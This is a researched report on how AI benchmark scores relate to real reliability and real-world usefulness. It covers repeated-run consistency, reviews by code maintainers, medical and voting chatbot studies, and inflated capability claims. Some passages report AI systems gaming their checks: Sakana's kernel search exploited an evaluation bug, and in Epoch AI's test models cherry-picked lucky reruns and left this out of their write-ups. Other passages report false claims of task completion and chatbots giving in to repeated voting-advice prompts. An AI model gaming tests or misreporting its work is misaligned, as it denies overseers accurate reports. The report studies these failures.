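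Some of the inconsistency came from the test itself. The simulated customer's wording varied between attempts, and technical errors counted as failures. Neither seems likely to explain a gap as large as the one between Astra and Kimi-K3.

### How consistency varies between tests

The best models are very consistent on some benchmarks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that require long chains of requests to other software. The leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points between pass@1 and pass^5, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. A model with an 88% chance of solving each task on each run would have lost about 35 points, so the leaders must have solved nearly the same tasks each time. The weaker models could also solve most of the tasks, but less reliably. All 19 models solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share they solved all five times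 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

Scores drop more on programming tests when a system has to succeed every time. On *SWE Atlas*, which covers questions about code, test writing and reorganising code, GPT-5.4 running in Codex averaged 43.5% but solved only 29.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. If it had had a 43.5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would have solved about 8% on all three, so much of its success was repeatable.

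The best model for a programming team can depend on whether the team can make several attempts at a task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had experts write tasks for unfamiliar software projects. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, and Astra did so on 36. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for a team that can check several attempts and keep the best, while Astra is better when the first attempt needs to be right.

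On the same test, Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied less between runs than any other model's, by about 0.4 points, but its results on individual tasks varied the most. Rises on some tasks cancelled out falls on others. A developer that reran the whole benchmark and reported a stable score would therefore have shown very little about whether a customer could rely on the model for a particular task.

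On other tests, even the overall score can vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, in which a model's score differed by up to six points depending on which run the researchers picked.

### The four dimensions of reliability

Success on repeated attempts is only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They wanted to measure reliability separately from how often an agent succeeds.

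| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing has changed? | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small disturbances? | Reword the task, make tools fail, change data formats |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to have failed? | Ask how confident it is after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the consequences? | Have an AI judge read the record of the run |

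The researchers measure consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task. A task solved in all five runs scores 1, one solved in four scores 0.36, and one solved in three scores 0.04. A task that the agent always fails also scores 1, because the outcome is consistent. Three other measures compare the kinds of action the agent took, their order, and the time and money it used across runs.

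Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways. They also introduced tool faults with a probability of 20% and changed details such as date formats and data field names.

Predictability has three measures. Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so assigning confidence at random would score about 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On a single task, an agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails.

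The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% could still have a high average.

### Accuracy and reliability over 24 months

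Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on tau-bench. Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools,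 but several did noticeably worse when someone merely reworded the request.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the updated results, explains the correction. The researchers also found that agents could access the GAIA answers, for example in a file stored with the task or in copies online, and blocked this access. The general trend remained after both changes and the addition of newer models.

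How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. From the lowest score to the highest, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by about 76% for accuracy and about 58% for reliability. By that comparison, reliability still lags but has improved substantially.

However, most of that improvement is in predictability, which partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it would appear more reliable just by solving more tasks. From the least to the most reliable agent overall, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84, but consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. The most accurate agent scored just 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence was little better than chance for deciding which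 of its answers to check.

AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' post about the first version, called the results tentative. The findings come from two benchmarks, each with one scaffold, and in November 2026 the tracker did not yet include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Thinkingbox suggests those two models are much more consistent than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher average score than Astra but solved only 82 tasks every time, while Astra solved 231. The slow progress that the Princeton researchers found may therefore have sped up in the second half of 2026, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic.

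Reliability is still worth measuring separately as models become more capable, because two agents with equal accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision, as Astra and Kimi-K3 do. The exception is an agent with 100% accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues agree would be perfectly consistent. They also accept that consistency is sometimes unwelcome, for instance in a tool meant to suggest new ideas.

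### Turning an inconsistent agent into a dependable service

A customer doesn't need every attempt to succeed if the service around the agent catches the failures. If a perfect test checks each program, an agent that succeeds only 80% of the time will almost always produce a working one within three attempts. This is the best argument against treating pass^k as the most important measure, and it applies to much programming work.

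If no test exists, the service can run the agent three times and take the majority answer. If errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, this raises the accuracy of an agent that is usually right, for example from 80% to about 90%. But it lowers the accuracy of an agent that is usually wrong, for example from 40% to about 35%.

A person can also check the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why programming assistants became so widely used despite being unreliable, since an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying if a programmer can reject it. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. Whether it is unacceptable depends on how much harm a failure does, and a 10% failure rate might be fine for sorting holiday photographs. Review also saves money only when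 checking an answer takes less work than producing it.

### When retries and checks fail

Retries are only as good as the check that decides when to stop. Suppose the check accepts every right answer and also lets through a share f of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

An agent that is right 80% of the time and retries until a check accepts its answer ends up right about 98% of the time if the check misses 10% of wrong answers. If the agent is right only 20% of the time, the same check gets it to 71%, and more attempts cannot raise that figure. If the agent can never do the task, more attempts only raise the chance that the check accepts a wrong answer, which reaches 88% after 20 attempts. *Inference Scaling fLaws*, a paper listed on the page of Princeton's SAgE research group,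 is about this limit.

AI judges can miss safety violations that simple rules catch. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge full transcripts of agents' work and the code of the grading program. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the researchers' own grading system had caught. It missed the same 12 when it was also given the activity logs. Programmed rules caught these violations by comparing the agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests using fixed rules wherever someone can write them.

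Many failures also look like successes. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models on Thinkingbox. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something in the database and ended the conversation normally, so a manager who checked only for those two things would have counted the task as done. About 43% of the failures included an unwanted change, such as a duplicate record. Sediqin and colleagues audited five agent setups on 108 professional tasks and found false claims of completion from every model.

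Thinkingbox resets the database after each attempt, but a company can't easily recall a payment or an email, and some actions can't be undone at all. If an agent refunds the wrong customer and then tries again, the second attempt might refund the right one and leave the first mistake in place. The company can reduce this risk by letting the agent work on a copy, or by having a person approve its changes before they become final, but it then has to pay for the extra time and checking.

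Retrying also doesn't help when the same failure recurs. Claude Opus 5 failed 106 of the Thinkingbox tasks on all 20 attempts. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and their failures tended to repeat. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that had added hazards. The average score of the five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in one attempt, but it solved only 44% of the hazardous versions in at least one of four attempts. Most of the losses were on tasks that models could no longer solve at all, so greater ability would help these agents more than greater consistency.

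Milder disturbances mainly affect consistency. Ye and colleagues randomly made tools fail or respond slowly in up to 60% of requests. Three models still solved nearly as many tasks at least once in three attempts, but the share they solved in all three fell by up to 24 percentage points. Customers would notice many more failures, even though a demonstration that needs only one success could look just as good.

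### How consistent people are

Thinkingbox reports results only for AI models, so it gives no human pass^20 for comparison. The nearest figure is from a check on the simulated customers, in which Li and colleagues had two people independently judge whether 120 of the customers' replies were supported by the facts the customers had been given. The two agreed on 114, or 95%. All six disagreements were about replies that an automated check had flagged as doubtful, and each reviewer changed some answers after discussing them. This agreement rate doesn't show how often one person would handle the same refund correctly 20 times.

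Pass^20 would be a harsh standard for people too. A clerk who handled 96.4% of attempts correctly, with the same chance of success on every task, would have a pass^20 of about 48%. That is almost the same as Claude Opus 5's, even though Opus 5 gets only 66.5% of attempts right. The clerk would occasionally fail at any task, while Opus 5 succeeds every time on nearly half the tasks and never on a fifth of them. A business comparing the two would need both pass@1 and pass^20, and would need to consider how much each mistake would cost.

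Measuring a person's consistency is harder because people remember earlier attempts. After being corrected, a clerk can usually avoid the same mistake the next day, whereas each attempt on Thinkingbox starts with no memory of the last. The clerk's memory is useful to an employer, but it makes repeated attempts hard to compare with the agent's. A fair test would have to disguise the repeated tasks or space them out, and give the clerk and the agent the supervision each would normally have at work.

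## From test scores to real work

Even when a developer runs a sound benchmark honestly and its model passes the same tasks every time, the score covers only those tasks under those conditions. A buyer has different tasks, often with vaguer instructions and with people involved, and has to guess from the score how the model will do on them. How safe that guess is depends on the benchmark's construct validity, or how well it measures the ability in question. Researchers can study this by examining how people build benchmarks or by comparing scores with results outside the test.

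### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and an AI model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then picked out 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

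An expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring rule and the paper's claims. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the scoring rule requires an exact match on the final answer. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers this way. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the percentages below are approximate.

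| What the experts looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. For example, researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means. Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

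A well-defined benchmark can also cover too narrow a range of tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle the awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests that AI companies now put in their launch tables. A poorly documented benchmark might also predict quite well how a model does useful work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to check benchmarks using their scores. Different mathematics tests should rank models in broadly the same order, and their results should be more similar to each other than to the results of tests of unrelated skills. But tests with similar results may share a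 flaw, such as grading by software alone. To find such a flaw, someone has to compare the scores with the judgement of people who do the work.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR made this comparison for SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them who had written each change, and asked them to accept it or request improvements, as they would in their normal work.

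Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The models passed about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers accepted their work on about 21%. This adjustment raises the acceptance rate to about 31%, which is still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, and its averages suggest a figure of about 45%.

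The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. Other changes broke something else in the project, and some passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. The kinds of failure shifted as models improved. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures involved only code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

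Fussy reviewing doesn't explain the gap. When METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half of their benchmark scores. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, that person's standards may account for some of the difference.

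METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would usually get to revise the work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

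### Why METR and OpenAI found different faults

METR's calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes on 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected good work on only one task. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the same benchmark found tests that could reject good work in 75 of 138 tasks.

The two results differ mainly because METR and OpenAI looked at different tasks. OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model kept failing, where unfair tests were likely to be common. METR's failed changes came from a pilot and a later check, and many were probably ordinary mistakes. OpenAI also asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether it had rejected one, so a test could be unfair by OpenAI's standard even if it had rejected only bad changes.

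METR's sample was also small and not random. Even if it had been random, one task in 27 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%. The 75 tasks that OpenAI identified make up 15% of the full benchmark, so both findings could be right.

### Developers' output at one company

At work, a programmer can correct an AI model or ask it to try again, which METR's study did not allow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company where this was possible. In June 2025, its technology chief set engineers a target of using AI to double their accepted pull requests per month within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month before the target to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

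People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality.

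To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. By April 2026, AI use was associated with about 1.5 times as much output. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so even the 1.5 estimate is uncertain.

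This is good evidence that models with high coding scores can be very useful, but much weaker evidence that a higher score makes a model more useful. Anthropic released three new models during the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which reviewers considered large advances. Developers who used AI did not gain significantly more than other developers after any of these releases. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It would also have missed any improvement that reached everyone, for instance through better automated code review.

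The company accepted about 85% of pull requests at the end of the study, down from 91% earlier. That is far higher than the acceptance rate in METR's study, probably in part because developers had corrected the AI's work. But the company's reviews became less thorough. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The company may therefore have accepted some code that METR's maintainers would have sent back. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reversals misses many defects and any long-term difficulty in maintaining the code.

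The company was also an unusually good place to use AI, with no limit on spending for the tools. In projects started since 2022, developers' output rose by 44% when they adopted AI. In older projects it rose by 12%, an increase that could be due to chance. This difference between newer and older projects may help explain an earlier METR experiment, in which AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. Those developers were working on mature projects in early 2025, when the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

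### Medical advice for the public

Programmers can often spot an AI model's mistakes, but patients usually lack the knowledge to do so. Andrew Bean, who led the review of benchmarks, also led a randomised experiment on medical advice, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). His team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having a health problem at home. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

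The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model or its users named at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
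| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot did better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies that they succeeded a little under half the time. When choosing what to do, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average. People were right about 43% of the time, and having a chatbot made no significant difference.

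Some of the loss happened because participants left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. An even larger loss came after the model named a relevant condition, because many participants left it out of their answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

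The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one of them to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also repeated the study with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

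That second result raises a doubt about Thinkingbox and tau2-bench, the office and customer-service tests in which an AI model plays the customer. The doubt may be smaller for these tests, since someone asking for a routine refund is probably easier to imitate than someone trying to make sense of their symptoms.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far out of date. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details and at making the most likely condition clear. The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots. But a developer that relied on exam scores in 2024 would have missed a large problem.

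### Questions about voting

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven chatbots practical questions about voting in the US midterm elections. NPR reported the results in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

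The chatbots' error rates varied widely around the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four (three Google products and Perplexity) must have averaged about 7%.

Claude's result is surprising because a Claude model leads AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The researchers may have used a different Claude model, but the two tests also measure different things. Voting rules change and vary from place to place, so a good answer probably depends more on whether the chatbot looks up the current rules than on what the model learned in training. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

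Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through its programming interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. NPR then told them that the user was in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to both of NPR's invented voters, one liberal and one conservative. All five would have received full marks on a benchmark that used only the first prompt. OpenAI objected that NPR was trying to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about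 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a sample from September. The problem may well be rare, but people do repeat a question when they don't get an answer, so a chatbot that refuses only at first offers little protection.

Another study found that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated, as Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 13.9% because it also counts incomplete answers.

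Neither error rate shows whether voters would do better without chatbots, since people also find wrong information by other means. The UK AI Security Institute studied this around the UK's 2024 general election, when about one in eight voters used chatbots for information. People who used a chatbot to look up political issues learned roughly as much as people who used a search engine. This is encouraging, but it concerns knowledge of political issues, and a chatbot that explains a party's tax policy well could still give the wrong voter registration deadline.

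## Announced capabilities that failed outside checks

Most of the scores discussed so far were real but easy to overinterpret. In a few cases, though, the announced result was wrong, or its maker could not show that it was right. Outsiders got lower results for Llama 4 and o3 because the developers had tested a different system or setup. IQuest-Coder-V1 lost five points after its maker closed a loophole, and other claims failed more completely.

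Such cases become known because the claims failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies' claims fail. For that, a researcher would have to check every claim of one kind. Epoch AI has a method for doing this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It compares the scores that leading developers reported with those from its own runs. Epoch AI treats its own runs as a strong estimate of the true score, so a developer that used a better setup might look as if it had exaggerated.

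### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing startup HyperWrite, announced a model called Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". According to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Shumer said it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested and "clobbers" Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model nearly six times its size. Newer models overtook all three long ago.

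The announcement looked well prepared. The model was supposed to write a first answer, look for mistakes and correct them. In one example, it named Venus as the planet closest to the sun, then corrected its answer to Mercury. The Decoder reported that the company had used a standard tool to check the training data for overlap with the tests, and that anyone could download the model's weights.

Artificial Analysis tested the downloaded model and found that it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's free model of the same size. The firm then got access to a private version running on a server it did not control. This version performed impressively, though not as well as Shumer had claimed. A server can pass requests to any model, and in a statement that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, Artificial Analysis said it could not verify what it was testing. A later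 public release also gave significantly worse results.

Shumer apologised on 10 September, saying "I got ahead of myself", and promised a summary of what had gone wrong. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* reports that Shumer gave no clear explanation at the time. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, admitted that the advertised scores had not been reproducible. Chaudhary later published a post-mortem and released more of the model's files. According to VentureBeat, Shumer was still trying to validate the model at that point.

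Some critics alleged fraud, but a mix-up between versions or a bug in the testing code could also have produced scores that nobody else could reproduce. The failed tests do show that the people who announced the scores could not reliably say where the scores had come from. A customer who trusted the announcement would have downloaded a model worse than the free one it was supposed to improve on.

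### Sakana AI's faster programs

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. The company said some of the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 401* that the experiments used several leading models of the time and that the reasoning models solved the hardest challenges.

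A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. If the original kernel takes 10 milliseconds and a new one returns after 0.1 milliseconds, the speed-up is 100, even if the new kernel skipped the calculation. The speed-up is meaningful only if the new kernel gives the right output, so the test has to check the output as well as time the program.

A user of X called main_horse tried some of the kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer and found that the system had cheated. Sakana confirmed this on 22 February and thanked main_horse in an update, which the notes page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) adds that outside analysts had failed to confirm the speed-ups Sakana measured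 in its own tests.

The method made this kind of error likely. An evolutionary search produces many versions of a program, keeps the best and builds new versions from them. If one version finds a way to skip the work, it will be faster than any version that does the work, so the search will keep it. False results therefore tend to be among the largest speed-ups, which are also the ones a company is most likely to advertise.

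Clark still found some of the results impressive, and the flaw didn't affect every kernel. Along with its paper, Sakana had published a leaderboard of kernels and an archive of the programs, so main_horse could run them without asking permission. If Sakana had published only the speed-ups, readers couldn't have told which ones were real.

### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades.

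On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Those papers were enough to check the claim without any new mathematics.

Weil deleted the post. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged that the model had found existing work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, mocked it, as Slashdot recorded. Both were right, though they worked for OpenAI's competitors.

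Some of the criticism was too dismissive. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". But the person who keeps the list had missed those answers, so finding them was useful to mathematicians. Sellke's more careful wording would have credited GPT-5 with a good literature search without needing a retraction.

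The episode is also a poor guide to what AI can do now. The mathematician Terence Tao has since counted more than fifty problems solved with AI assistance, mostly easier ones, and about six hundred remain unsolved. Less than a year after Weil's post, an OpenAI system proved a far more important result about the flow of fluids.

### Accuracy claims and the law

Some companies advertise an accuracy rate that their customers can't easily check. In two cases, US authorities challenged such a rate under ordinary consumer-protection law.

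The first case, from 2024, involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. According to the Texas Attorney General, Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also cites a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, which is also 1 per 100,000.

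Few hospitals could have checked a rate that low. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no severe errors in n summaries is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that r is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. A hospital that checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

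The attorney general's investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. This is weaker evidence than a measurement of the real error rate, and Pieces denied both breaking the law and misrepresenting its rate. The settlement, announced on 18 September 2024, included disclosure requirements, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces paid nothing. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that Texas needed no new AI law to bring the case.

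The second case was easier to test. Workado sold a tool that guesses whether a person or an AI model wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. At that rate, it would misclassify about 47 of every 100 such texts instead of two.

The FTC's explanation is familiar from benchmarks. It alleged that Workado had tuned its model only for academic writing while telling customers it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The tool may have done much better on academic papers, but Workado had claimed its accuracy for "all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC's announcement doesn't name the independent testers or say how many texts they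 used, so the 53% figure is also hard to check, though a modest error in it would not make the 98% claim accurate.

Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making accuracy claims unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC for several years. The order became final on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The terms the FTC listed include no fine for the original claim, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

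These cases give companies some reason to keep their test records, but the penalties were light. It is also unclear how much testing the law requires. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. A regulator would find it harder to challenge a launch table that gives accurate scores on favourable tests, with the conditions in a footnote, than to challenge Workado's 98% claim.

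### When models report on their own research

A company may also get an inflated claim from the AI system itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether leading models can do a machine-learning research project from start to finish. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips but no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

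Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) say that Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But the method also made training much slower, and at similar running times the part that counted achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, which itself seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

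Both models reported better results than these. When their ideas did not work, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky ones, much as a developer can test many variants and publish the best score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the models' methods in detail without making clear that they had little effect or were not new.

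Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person relying on the write-ups would have needed the records of the runs to discover that the improvement was mainly noise, because most of the statements in the write-ups were not false. Epoch AI had those records and a human result to compare against.

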